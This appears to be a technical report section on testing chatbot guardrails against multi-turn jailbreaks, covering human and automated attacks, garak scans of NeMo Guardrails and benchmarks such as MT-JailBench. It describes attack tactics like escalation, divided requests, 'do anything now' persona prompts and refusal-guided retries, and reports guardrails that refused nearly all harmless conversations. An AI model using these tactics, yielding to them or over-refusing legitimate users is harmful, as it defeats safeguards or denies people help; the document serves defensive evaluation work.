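A chatbot's refusals can help an attacker by revealing which answer was wrong, so that the attacker can correct one answer at a time. The agents in *VAmoS Bench* were good at refusing to act for unverified callers, but they told those callers which answer was wrong. Similarly, a combination lock with three ten-digit dials can take 1,000 tries to open, but 30 are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit. A bank's chatbot should give the same reply whichever answer is wrong, and the bank should limit the number of attempts.

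Automated attacks use a second language model to read each reply and write the next attempt. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* lists PAIR, an early example, among multi-turn attacks and reports that it succeeds in about twenty queries. Li, Han and colleagues count it as a single-turn attack, presumably because the prompt that finally works is one message. The difference matters to a defender because, if every attempt opens a new chat, a guardrail that tracks one conversation at a time has only one suspicious message to examine.

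Other methods search over whole conversations. Tempest, which Ma and colleagues used in their tests, tries several continuations from each point and follows the promising ones. A bank customer cannot normally return to the fourth turn and try five different messages there. They have to start again and hope for similar replies. But if the browser holds the history, they can go back to any turn, which is another reason to keep the history on the server.

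### What human attackers achieved in 2024

Li, Han and colleagues compiled Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), the best-known collection of multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. They commissioned experienced testers to attack four defences, all built on Meta's Llama-3-8B model. Each defence changed the model itself, through training or its internal workings, and the researchers added no separate filter or guardrail.

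The testers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same one. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against the CYGNET defence, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

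The automated attacks had only one turn, so the comparison can't separate the effect of human skill from that of extra turns. Li, Han and colleagues caution against reading it as proof that human attackers are better. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but the testers could use as many turns as they liked and might have needed only one for some of these attacks.

The published dataset contains 537 successful conversations with 2,912 user messages, about five per conversation. The testers assigned each conversation one main tactic from a list of seven. "Hidden intention streamline" covers escalation and divided requests, and "request framing" includes pretexts. In "echoing", the user supplies a harmful statement and asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand it, which is close to building on the bot's own answer. The other four tactics can each fit into a single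 message: direct requests, disguised wording, demands for a particular output format, and inputs crafted to produce a particular response.

The list omits digression and false claims about completed steps because every attack aimed to elicit harmful content. The dataset also leaves out failed attempts, so counting its tactics cannot show which one works most often.

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues had few automated multi-turn attacks to compare with their human testers, and they left out Crescendo because its code was not yet public. Ma and colleagues could later use X-Teaming, in which several models plan and revise an attack together. It succeeded on every HarmBench request against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B and on 87% against Llama-3-8B. Both targets are small, old models, but the test no longer needed skilled human testers.

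Li, Han and colleagues also suggested condensing multi-turn attacks into single messages. Other researchers did so in 2025, and *Defensive M2S* (2026) reports that the condensed versions often did better than the originals, by up to 17.5%. So for harmful content, what a conversation contains can matter more than how it is spread over several turns. This may not apply to path rules, because an attacker who sends only one message cannot wait for the bot to reach a later step.

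A low attack success rate on replayed MHJ conversations is weak evidence that a new bot is safe. The transcripts are fixed, so the sixth message arrives unchanged even if the bot refused the fifth, whereas an adaptive attacker would have responded to the refusal. *Beyond Single-Turn*, by Li, Shen and colleagues, distinguishes fixed transcripts from interactive tests, in which each message depends on the previous reply.

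### Bare models and guardrails

The evidence for pretexts, divided requests and building on earlier answers comes mainly from bare models like those in MHJ. Kaya and colleagues tested digression and forged history on models protected only by a system prompt. Nakash and colleagues attacked agents whose rules were also in a prompt, and they argue that an effective test of such agents has to draw on the policy itself, so a standard set of jailbreaks would probably miss a bank's own weak points.

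Feedback-guided retry has also beaten separate guardrails. Summarising earlier work, *Defensive M2S* reports that TAP, which searches through many candidate prompts, had a success rate above 80% while getting past guardrails such as Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier. The figure is secondhand, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely compared attacks under equal conditions, so it is a poor basis for ranking TAP against other methods.

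Ma and colleagues made a more direct comparison by applying PROACT and SAGE, two defences meant for single messages, separately at each turn. The results for HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

| Defence | Tempest succeeds | X-Teaming succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| PROACT at each turn | 3% | 64% |
| SAGE at each turn | 5% | 86% |

Checking each turn separately almost completely stopped one automated attack but often failed against the other, X-Teaming. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to X-Teaming's more sophisticated escalation across turns. Their defence, which considers the conversation history, first refused more than 70% of attacks at the second turn or later. That figure partly reflects how sensitive their detector is, but it also means that the defence stopped some attacks at the opening message.

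Llama Guard, PROACT and SAGE all look for harmful content. None of them enforces a written sequence of steps in a conversation, so their failures don't show how often an attacker could make dialogue rails start the wrong flow or skip a step.

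## Two tests of NeMo Guardrails under attack

Two published experiments attacked NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA ran an automated scanner against one of its sample chatbots, with and without dialogue rails, but nearly all the attacks were single messages. A team of mostly academic researchers attacked the framework over several turns but tested only its check for harmful input. Both experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence of whether a user could get the bank's bot to skip its identity check.

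### NVIDIA's scan of its sample bot

garak, an open-source scanner that NVIDIA maintains, sends known attacks to a chatbot and scores the replies. It calls each attack a probe and groups related probes into modules. A detector then examines each reply for a simple sign of success or failure, such as a particular phrase or a piece of program code. The protection rate is the share of replies that pass.

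NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* compares the results of attacks on four versions of the ABC bot, an assistant that answers employees' questions about a fictional company's policies. All four run on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The first has no protection. The second adds general instructions in the prompt, the third also adds dialogue rails that refuse unwanted topics, and the fourth also adds moderation rails that use a model to check input and output. Here are five of the twelve modules in the published table.

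| Module | What the attack tries to get | No protection | Instructions | Instructions and dialogue rails | All of these and moderation rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dan | A character who ignores all rules | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| malwaregen | Malicious program code | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| snowball | A confident but wrong "yes" | 34.5% | 82.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| continuation | A sentence completed with a slur | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
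| goodside | Three unrelated tricks | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Adding dialogue rails to the instructions raised the protection rate in nine of the twelve modules and lowered it in none. This improvement is plausible even though the attacks target content, because a flow that detects an unwanted topic can refuse the request before the model answers it. But these rails only refuse topics and don't impose an order of steps, so the scan could not have found a skipped step.

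Some of the improvement also depends on what the detectors count as a pass. In the snowball module, the detector passes any reply that doesn't begin with "yes", so a bot that declines to discuss the puzzles would pass nearly every time without being any better at solving them. On the module's graph puzzles, the bot passed 60.8% of the time with instructions alone and 99.8% with dialogue rails.

A refusal can also count as a failure. The glitch module prompts the bot to repeat unusual strings of characters and fails any reply that doesn't contain them. The pass rate fell from 43.6% to 4.8% when NVIDIA added dialogue rails, probably because the bot treated the request as off topic. The published table leaves this module out.

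### What the "dan" scores measure

"Dan" stands for "do anything now". Most of the prompts in this module ask the model to play a character with no restrictions, and many users once shared such prompts online. Of all the prompts in the published scan, these most resemble the jailbreaks that people write by hand, and the bot did worst against them.

NVIDIA also published the scanner's detailed output. In NVIDIA's *garak run* for the bot with instructions only, the 40.7% is an average over 15 probes, each with five replies. Two detectors scored every reply. One checked for a sign specific to the attack, usually that the bot had taken on the character. The other failed any reply that lacked the wording of a refusal. NVIDIA's *garak run* for the bot with dialogue rails has the same structure, so both scores can be broken down in the same way.

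| | Instructions only | With dialogue rails |
|---|---|---|
| Replies without the attack's specific sign of success | 69% | 81% |
| Replies with recognised refusal wording | 12% | 41% |
| Average of the two, as published | 41% | 61% |
| Probes whose specific sign appeared in at least one of five replies | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

About 70% of the improvement came from the refusal detector. With instructions only, the bot never gave the specific sign of a successful attack on seven probes, but it also never refused in wording the detector recognised, so each of these probes scored 50%. A good part of the rise from 41% to 61% may therefore have come from the bot refusing in wording the detector recognised, which is less valuable than resisting more attacks.

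The last row is most relevant when a user keeps retrying. According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner now also reports how many prompts succeed at least once in k tries, using the same estimator as Nakash and colleagues. As measured by the attack-specific detector, dialogue rails reduced the success rate per reply from 31% to 19%, but seven probes still succeeded within five tries.

They weren't all the same seven. One prompt never produced its specific sign with instructions alone but did so in all five tries with dialogue rails. Dialogue rails change the prompt the model receives, which may have affected its response. Five replies per probe are too few to settle such details. garak now calculates confidence intervals, but only for samples of at least 30.

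The fall from 61.3% to 52.7% with moderation rails is harder to explain. Those rails block messages and replies, so they should not make the bot easier to attack. If the scan again used 15 probes with five replies each, the fall is 13 of 150 detector verdicts, and chance could explain some of it. The refusal detector could explain more if it didn't count the moderation rails' stock message as a refusal. Either explanation is more likely than the moderation rails having weakened the bot.

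### The update proposed in March 2026

A March 2026 draft of NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, then an open proposal, reports a new scan of the ABC bot running on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. NVIDIA's documentation still had the older table on 10 June, and the release notes for version 0.24 don't mention a new scan, so the figures are best treated as provisional. These are the figures for six of the 16 modules.

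| Module | No protection | Instructions | Instructions and dialogue rails | All of these and moderation rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dan | 16% | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| tap | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| topic | 45% | 13% | 45% | 47% |
| grandma | 67% | 18% | 51% | 100% |
| promptinject | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| malwaregen | 100% | 54% | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, dialogue rails contributed very little. Compared with the unprotected model, they raised the score in three modules, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in eleven. Seven of those eleven were already at 100% and could not improve, but "dan" and "tap" could have. Moderation rails brought 14 of the 16 modules to 100%.

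The "topic" row is the most relevant to dialogue rails. This module tries to get the bot to discuss controversial subjects, and NVIDIA included dialogue rails in this bot to refuse unwanted topics. The rails made no difference to the score, probably because the bot's flows cover only a few unwanted topics, so messages on other subjects go to the model.

The instructions-only scores look wrong. They are lower than the unprotected model's scores in 12 of the 16 modules, compared with two of 12 in the 2023 scan. The most extreme case is "promptinject", which tries to make the bot drop its task and follow the attacker's instructions. The score in this module falls from 100% to 10% with instructions and returns to 100% with dialogue rails, although that version has the instructions too. The unprotected model's perfect scores may be just as unreliable. It would be surprising if an undefended model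 resisted every attack of this kind, and some detectors could count empty or broken replies caused by a fault as resistance.

The draft kept the old commentary, which describes general instructions as reducing attack success and the protection from dialogue rails alone as good. The draft's own table contradicts the first claim in most rows. With dialogue rails and no moderation rails, the bot scored 25% on "dan" and 0% on "tap".

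The new scores also use a different summary. The 2023 table gives the mean of a module's results, while the proposed one gives the lower quartile, which about a quarter of the results fall below. The lower quartile is a sensible choice for security because high scores on a few easy probes can't make up for low scores on several others, but it makes the two tables hard to compare. Using it for the 2023 "dan" results would lower the score with dialogue rails from 61% to about 45%, and the score with instructions only from 41% to about 35%. The fall from 61% in one table to 25% in the other therefore reflects the new summary as well as a different model and possibly different probes.

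### How much of the scan is adaptive

The name "tap" refers to TAP, the automated search for a prompt that works. The table gives only the module's name, so it doesn't show whether NVIDIA ran a live search or garak's cached version, which replays a fixed list of prompts generated earlier. The 11% score with all rails on is a serious result if the search was live. If NVIDIA ran the cached version, old prompts that weren't tailored to this bot still got past every rail. The score was also 11% with instructions alone, so there is no sign that the rails helped.

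Most of the "dan" prompts are also stored. A perfect score on them is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have circulated for years and a model may have learned to recognise them in training. Stored prompts also don't test how a system handles a user who reads each refusal and rewrites the next message.

One module in the proposed scan, "atkgen", comes closer to that user, because a second model writes each prompt after reading the bot's last reply. But the prompts are meant to provoke toxic language, and the unprotected bot already scored 98%, so the module could hardly show whether rails help. It also doesn't test whether a bot keeps to its topics.

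Neither scan measured how often the rails stopped legitimate users. NVIDIA acknowledges this and promised the analysis in a later release, a promise it was still making in June 2026. The omission matters most for the 14 scores of 100%, because a check strict enough to stop every "dan" prompt might also stop an employee who asks the bot to imagine that she is on parental leave. Rebedea and colleagues did measure how often legitimate requests were blocked in their much smaller test of moderation rails.

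### The same request, whole or divided

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, tested attacks that did span several turns. They disguised harmful requests with a simple code and prepared each request both as one long message and as a series of short ones. The two versions had nearly identical content, so any difference in the results should come mainly from splitting the request across turns. An attack like Crescendo doesn't allow this comparison because its gradual build-up has no natural single-message version.

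The researchers first attacked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta without a guardrail, and labelled the results by hand. On average, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%, but the effect of dividing a message varied by model. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only as one message. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as one message, and none worked only when divided.

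Comprehension explains some of this, because a model can't carry out a request it doesn't understand. GPT-3.5 understood 25% of the single messages and 17% of the divided ones. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that a model understood, the average success rates rose to 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for divided ones. They ran each prompt once and labelled 382 cases in all, so the figures for individual models are rough.

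### Giving the check the history

Next, the researchers tested whether a guardrail would block the attacks. They compared NeMo Guardrails with their own judge model, which sorts each message into one of four harmful categories or a harmless one. They ran each with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. By default, NeMo's check read each message alone, so they also built a version that received the whole conversation, and did the same for their judge. They counted an attack as blocked if a check flagged any message in the conversation.

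To measure false positives, the researchers used harmless requests written in the same code. Some contained alarming words, as a question about preventing domestic abuse does. They report one false-positive rate for each combination of check and model, and don't separate the versions with and without the history.

| | NeMo, GPT-3.5 | NeMo, GPT-4 | Judge, GPT-3.5 | Judge, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
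| Divided attacks missed, without history | 45.5% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Divided attacks missed, with history | 62.2% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Single-message attacks missed | 50.0% | 51.8% | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 0% | 96.1% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Harmless conversations with alarming words flagged | 1.7% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 35.7% |

With GPT-3.5, both checks missed more attacks when they had the conversation history. This is unexpected, because only a check that reads the whole conversation can put a divided request back together. Gibbs and colleagues infer that NeMo's systems are not optimised for multi-turn attacks, but that can't be the full explanation, because their own judge also got worse.

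The prompt's format may have contributed. NeMo's version pasted the history and the new message together into a space meant for one user message, then had the model decide whether to block it. But the judge's miss rate also more than tripled, even though its prompt kept the two apart. A more general explanation is that a fragment that looks strange alone can look ordinary after several similar ones, particularly if the bot has responded politely to each. The history would then make a weak model less likely to flag the fragment, as gradual escalation does.

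With GPT-4, both checks caught every divided attack with or without the history, so the comparison can't show whether the history affected detection. The evidence that history hurts therefore comes from one obsolete model. It doesn't undermine the argument that some rules require a record of earlier turns, but a model given the transcript may not use it well. A variable such as `$verified` avoids this problem because it needs no interpretation.

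An attack that NeMo misses must still succeed against the model. On average, 24.1% of the divided attacks succeeded against the eight models. If that rate also applied to the attacks that NeMo missed, about 11% of all the attacks would have succeeded without the history and 15% with it. But the test assumes that one flag ends the attack. In a real chat, a user who gets a stock refusal can usually reword the message and carry on.

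### Why GPT-4 flagged almost everything

With GPT-4, NeMo's check stopped every divided attack, but it also flagged 96.1% of the harmless conversations, so it hardly distinguished the two. A shop that used it would turn away nearly everyone who wrote in this way. The researchers' own judge, running on the same model, also stopped every divided attack but flagged only 2.1% of the plain harmless conversations. The problem therefore lay mainly in the instructions that NeMo's check received.

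Those instructions told the model to block messages that contained code or garbled language, among other things. The harmless test messages were in code and may well have looked garbled. GPT-4 may have applied this rule more faithfully than GPT-3.5, which flagged none of the plain harmless conversations. If so, the 96.1% overstates how often ordinary customers, who don't write in code, would have been refused.

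The counting rule also inflates the figure. A request divided across several messages gives the check many chances to raise a flag, and a single flag counts as stopping the conversation. A check that flagged 24% of messages at random would stop about 96% of 12-message conversations, whether or not they were attacks. With a single message the check has only one chance, which helps explain why NeMo with GPT-4 missed none of the divided attacks but 51.8% of the same attacks sent whole. Tests of a guardrail on conversations should therefore include harmless conversations of the same length.

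When it ran on GPT-3.5, even the better judge flagged 77.1% of harmless conversations that contained alarming words, compared with 6.4% of other harmless conversations. With GPT-4, the rate for conversations with alarming words fell to 35.7%. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that both systems often react to harmful-looking words without understanding the request. This would be a problem for a bank, because honest customers often write about fraud and stolen cards.

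### What the harmful-input test leaves out

The researchers tested an input moderation rail, using a prompt that asks a model whether a message breaks a policy and should be blocked. The test involved no flow or required step. However, the paper describes NeMo Guardrails as comparing messages with known examples by similarity, which resembles how the framework finds labels for dialogue rails.

Even a miss rate of zero on coded harmful requests would be no reason to expect the bank's bot to ask its security questions before giving a balance. The judge is slightly more relevant to topic rules, because one of its four categories covers advice that a chatbot isn't qualified to give, including personal financial advice. A similar check could help enforce the bank's ban on investment advice when the request is clear from the message.

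The attacks were also fixed in advance rather than adaptive, and an ordinary user would probably not write in code. The results show how these checks handled one unusual kind of divided request in 2024, using models that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Repeating the tests with current tools

Anyone who wants newer figures can now run similar tests on their own rules. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (September 2026) describes an open-source platform that evaluates NeMo Guardrails configurations on a developer's own machine and connects to garak. garak now includes GOAT, a multi-turn attack in which a model reads each reply and plans its next message. Neither of NVIDIA's tables includes results for GOAT. Running it against the ABC bot with and without dialogue rails would test those rails under a multi-turn attack, which neither published experiment did, although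 GOAT is usually used to elicit harmful content.

A retest should use a recent version of the framework. According to NVIDIA, before version 0.24.0 the newer engine could treat an unreadable answer from a content-safety model as a successful check. The server's checking service could also return a pass when the requested rails could not run. A test on an older version might therefore record that an attack got past a rail when the rail had not worked at all. Version 0.24.0 also lets developers run several input checks in order, each with its own prompt and model, and stops at the first one that blocks the input.

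Newer comparisons of guardrails are better at reporting how the guardrails affect legitimate users. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, worked with NVIDIA to compare safety classifiers on three open datasets. It reports both the share of unsafe content that each classifier caught and the share of safe content that it allowed. A check that flagged almost everything, as NeMo's did with GPT-4, would score well on the first measure but badly on the second. However, these comparisons still test content checks rather than dialogue rules.

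To test a developer's own rules, NVIDIA describes a policy compliance rate, for which a judge model compares the bot's responses with the expected ones. It recommends running the judge several times to find inconsistent verdicts and having people label a sample for each policy. This measure suits a path rule better than a list of known jailbreaks does, because the expected response can depend on the step. The bank could write pairs of conversations that end with the same request for a balance, where only one of the two customers has passed the identity check. The bot would have to give that customer the balance and ask the other its security questions, so a bot that refused everyone or helped everyone would score poorly.

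## How MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks

Studies of multi-turn attacks use different harmful requests, turn limits, target model versions, judges and stopping rules, and these differences can affect the measured success rate more than the attack does. A developer who tests a bot with the attack that has the highest published rate may therefore not be using the strongest one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, avoids comparing published multi-turn rates directly for this reason. *MT-JailBench*, written mostly by researchers at UC Berkeley, ran five attacks under the same conditions, and the ranking changed.

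### How retries raise a success rate

Many studies count a request as a success if any attempt at it succeeds, so an attack that gets more attempts tends to score higher. For example, if each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the attack itself is no better.

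*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks. One had 392 tries at each request and scored 89%, while the other had a single try and scored 31%. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so we can't tell from these figures which attack is better.

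Changing the number of tries can even reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewords a request with one that places it in a story. Against Vicuna, a small open model, the rewording attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the story attack on 32%. But the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 replies per request and the story attack only one. When the researchers allowed both at most five replies, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. They also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

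Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. If half of the requests have a 20% chance of success per try and the rest have none, the average is still 10%, but ten tries succeed on only 45% of the requests. In one *MT-JailBench* experiment, an attack still had not succeeded on some requests after 15 complete runs.

An adaptive attacker also learns from refusals, so later tries may be better than the first. But a refusal that stays in the conversation can make another refusal more likely. And if a bank locks an account after three failed identity checks, a fourth try cannot succeed. Running ten tries and counting the successes is therefore safer than calculating the result from one.

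Repeating a harmful request unchanged can also work. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B once each, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one successful reply according to the strictest of three judges, or 42% according to an informal reading by hand. They recommend giving the unmodified request as many tries as the attack gets, to separate the effect of the attack's wording from that of repetition.

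### How the judge changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers read, the model had merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

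A judge's errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. Let s be the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. The measured rate is then, on average,

r × s + f × (1 − s).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference in its errors.

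Retries make false positives more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of failed replies as successes. If an attack that never works gets 50 tries and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will report at least one success 64% of the time.

### The five modules and the fixed conditions

*MT-JailBench* divides every attack into five modules:

- The attack strategy is the general plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
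- Prompt generation turns the plan into messages, either in advance or one at a time after each reply.
- The evaluation function is the judge, which scores each reply.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, go back, start again or stop. It has no connection with the flows in NeMo Guardrails.
- Prompt refinement rewords a message that failed.

An attacker who wants investment advice from a bank's bot might use the strategy of moving the conversation from savings to shares. Prompt generation produces a question about inflation and then one about shares, which the bot refuses to answer. The evaluation function scores the refusal as a failure, flow control triggers a retry, and prompt refinement rewords the question.

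The five attacks MT-JailBench compares are Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker. Chain of Attack tracks how close the replies are getting to the attacker's goal. Foot-in-the-Door starts with a harmless request and moves towards the goal in small steps. ActorBreaker approaches the subject through related people or things. The attacker sees only the text of the replies.

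MT-JailBench tested every attack with the same 159 HarmBench requests. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote all the attack messages, and GPT-4o did all the judging. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. This comparison included no separate guardrail.

MT-JailBench ran each attack with two budgets. The larger budget kept the original attack's settings where possible and allowed up to 50 messages per request. The smaller one allowed 10 messages and at most three retries per turn, and did not let a failed attack start again. Under either budget, a conversation could have at most five turns, so any further messages were retries or came from starting again. A retry presumably replaces both the failed message and the refusal, which a customer using a bank's chatbot cannot do.

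MT-JailBench also scored the results in two ways. The first used each attack's own judge. The second counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed: the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and the judge used by the other three attacks, which rates harmfulness on a five-point scale.

### How the ranking changed

The results for GPT-4o show the effect of each change.

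| Attack | Own judge, 50 messages | Own judge, 10 messages | All three judges, 50 messages | All three judges, 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, the oldest of the five attacks, rose from fourth place to first. The smaller budget hurt ActorBreaker most, because it normally retries a failed attempt through a different person or thing. Foot-in-the-Door was hurt most by stricter judging, as its own judge had counted 86.8% of the requests as successes but all three judges agreed on only 17.6%.

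With the smaller budget and all three judges, the results for the four models were as follows.

| Target model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 17.6% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 18.9% | 22.6% |

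Chain of Attack had the highest success rate against GPT-5, 81.1%, when it used its own judge and the larger budget. Under the stricter conditions, the highest rate was 25.2%, for X-Teaming.

Even under equal conditions, the ranking depends on the message budget. With all three judges and 50 messages, X-Teaming came first on all four models, but with 10 messages Crescendo came first on three of them. A defender should therefore choose a budget close to what a real user could manage. Crescendo's leads were only 4 to 8 percentage points, which could be chance with 159 requests. Its rate on GPT-4o even rose by 5 points when the budget shrank.

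The low scores for Foot-in-the-Door may be partly unfair. An attack's own judge also determines when it stops. If that judge is too lenient, the attack can end early with a reply that the other two judges reject. With a stricter judge, Foot-in-the-Door might have continued and done better. Requiring all three judges to agree can also discard real successes, and the judges may share some errors because they all used GPT-4o.

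### Which module matters most

To find out which module matters most, *MT-JailBench* starts with Crescendo and replaces one module at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Each attack targeted GPT-4o and could send up to 20 messages. Replacing prompt generation reduced the success rate substantially, while replacing refinement or flow control made a moderate difference. The paper therefore attributes most of the variation in performance to prompt generation.

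Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, both write each message after reading the previous reply. The other three plan their messages in advance and reword any that fail. The researchers suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may do better because they make better use of the replies. If so, fixed replies should make a bank's bot harder to attack, because they give the attacker less information to use in the next message.

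The finding comes from tests on one target with a fairly small budget. MT-JailBench also had to simplify some modules to make them interchangeable. For example, Chain of Attack's flow control could no longer return to an earlier turn. Flow control might matter more with more messages and the original modules.

### A fixed set of dialogues

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests models with conversations written in advance. It contains 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, about half in Chinese and half in English. Annotators created them by chatting with GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, using one of seven kinds of attack and adapting each message to the last reply. The finished dialogues cannot adapt to a model tested later.

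The model being tested receives the recorded conversation up to a given turn and writes the next reply. A second model scores each turn from 1 to 10 on whether the reply recognises the risk, handles it safely and keeps to a consistent position. The dialogue's score is its lowest turn score, and anything below 7 counts as a successful attack.

Every model gets the same messages, so a developer can run them before and after changing a guardrail and attribute most of the difference in results to the change. Researchers can also use the dialogues to score detectors and to compare models turn by turn. For one kind of attack, Cao and colleagues found that safety scores fell markedly after the fourth turn. Length alone may not explain the drop, because the annotators were pressing harder by then.

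But the recording can misrepresent a conversation. A model that would have refused at the second turn has to continue from another model's more helpful reply. Kaya and colleagues' experiments with forged history suggest that this can make it more compliant, so the test may exaggerate the danger. The test may also understate the danger because, as in replays of the human-written MHJ conversations, the recorded user cannot react to a refusal. *MultiBreak*, a newer multi-turn set, reports success on a single attempt, which makes the number of tries clear but doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed.

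*MT-JailBench* measures persistence, but its results depend on how well Qwen-2.5-32B plays the attacker. A low success rate shows that this attacker usually failed within its budget, but a better model or a patient person might still succeed.

The success rates in the two benchmarks are not comparable either. Cao and colleagues report rates of 49% to 66% for 11 models in a repeat of the SafeDialBench test on 300 dialogues. A reply can score below the cut-off of 7 without fulfilling a harmful request, for example by handling a risk poorly, and most of the models' average scores in the main test were fairly close to that cut-off. The main judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a false-positive rate of 5.3% against human experts on 100 dialogues. This estimate is rough because it probably rests on two errors among 38 safe dialogues.

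### What a test of a dialogue-flow constraint would also need

Both benchmarks test for unsafe or harmful content, so neither would record a path violation such as a skipped identity check. *MT-JailBench* could still be a useful starting point, because its judge is replaceable and can read the whole conversation. The bank could replace the HarmBench requests with its own forbidden outcomes. The framework also supports defences that alter incoming messages or outgoing replies, but dialogue rails choose the bot's next step as well, so it would be simpler to treat the bot and its guardrail together as the target.

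The test would need labels for path violations at each turn, since a bot that takes the steps in the wrong order may still have completed them all by the end. For the identity rule, a program can label the turns by checking the framework's log to see whether `get_balance` ran before `check_identity` succeeded. For the ban on investment advice, people need to label a sample that includes unclear cases, such as a comparison of two funds' past returns. The bank can then measure the judge's errors against that sample. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting such errors separately for each system and attack.

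It would also need legitimate digressions as controls, so that a bot cannot score well by refusing every change of subject. Halfway through the identity check, a customer might ask why the bank wants their date of birth, or when the local branch closes. A good bot answers and then returns to the check. The bank should also include plain requests for a balance in ten separate chats, to measure how often the bot breaks the rule without an attack.

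*EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the conversation's state resets between trials. This is especially important for dialogue rails, because if `$verified` is still true from the previous trial, the bot will give the balance without asking any questions, and the test will record a violation the attacker didn't cause. A similar problem arises if the test goes back to an earlier turn and restores the text but not the variables. A realistic test would leave refusals in the conversation or start a new chat.

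Finally, the test should record which step failed, because the same bad reply can have different causes. For example, the bot might recommend a fund because of any of several faults, each with a different remedy.

| Fault in the log | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The model labelled the request as a question about savings | Add examples that separate the two labels |
| No flow matched, so the model chose the next step | Add a flow, or replace the fallback with a fixed refusal |
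| The refusal flow ran, but the model wrote advice into the reply | Give the refusal a fixed text |

From the success rate alone, the bank could not tell the three failures apart, and it might add examples when the fault was a missing fixed text.

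## Training a model to notice when a user leaves the topic

A developer can ban a subject by writing a dialogue rail that refuses it, but customers will raise far more subjects than anyone can write flows for. The developer can instead describe the bot's job in plain English and train a language model to recognise messages that fall outside it. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA tried this with a small set of synthetic conversations in *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024). NVIDIA now offers a model trained on their data as a topic check for NeMo Guardrails.

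### How the researchers made the dialogues

Language models wrote all the training data. GPT-4 Turbo listed 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, including health, banking and travel. For each scenario it wrote a topical instruction, a paragraph specifying which subjects a bot may discuss, how the conversation should go and how to handle awkward cases, such as a customer who has forgotten their ID. A model then wrote two conversations per scenario, 1,080 in all, with about ten user messages each. Both the user and the bot kept to the instruction throughout.

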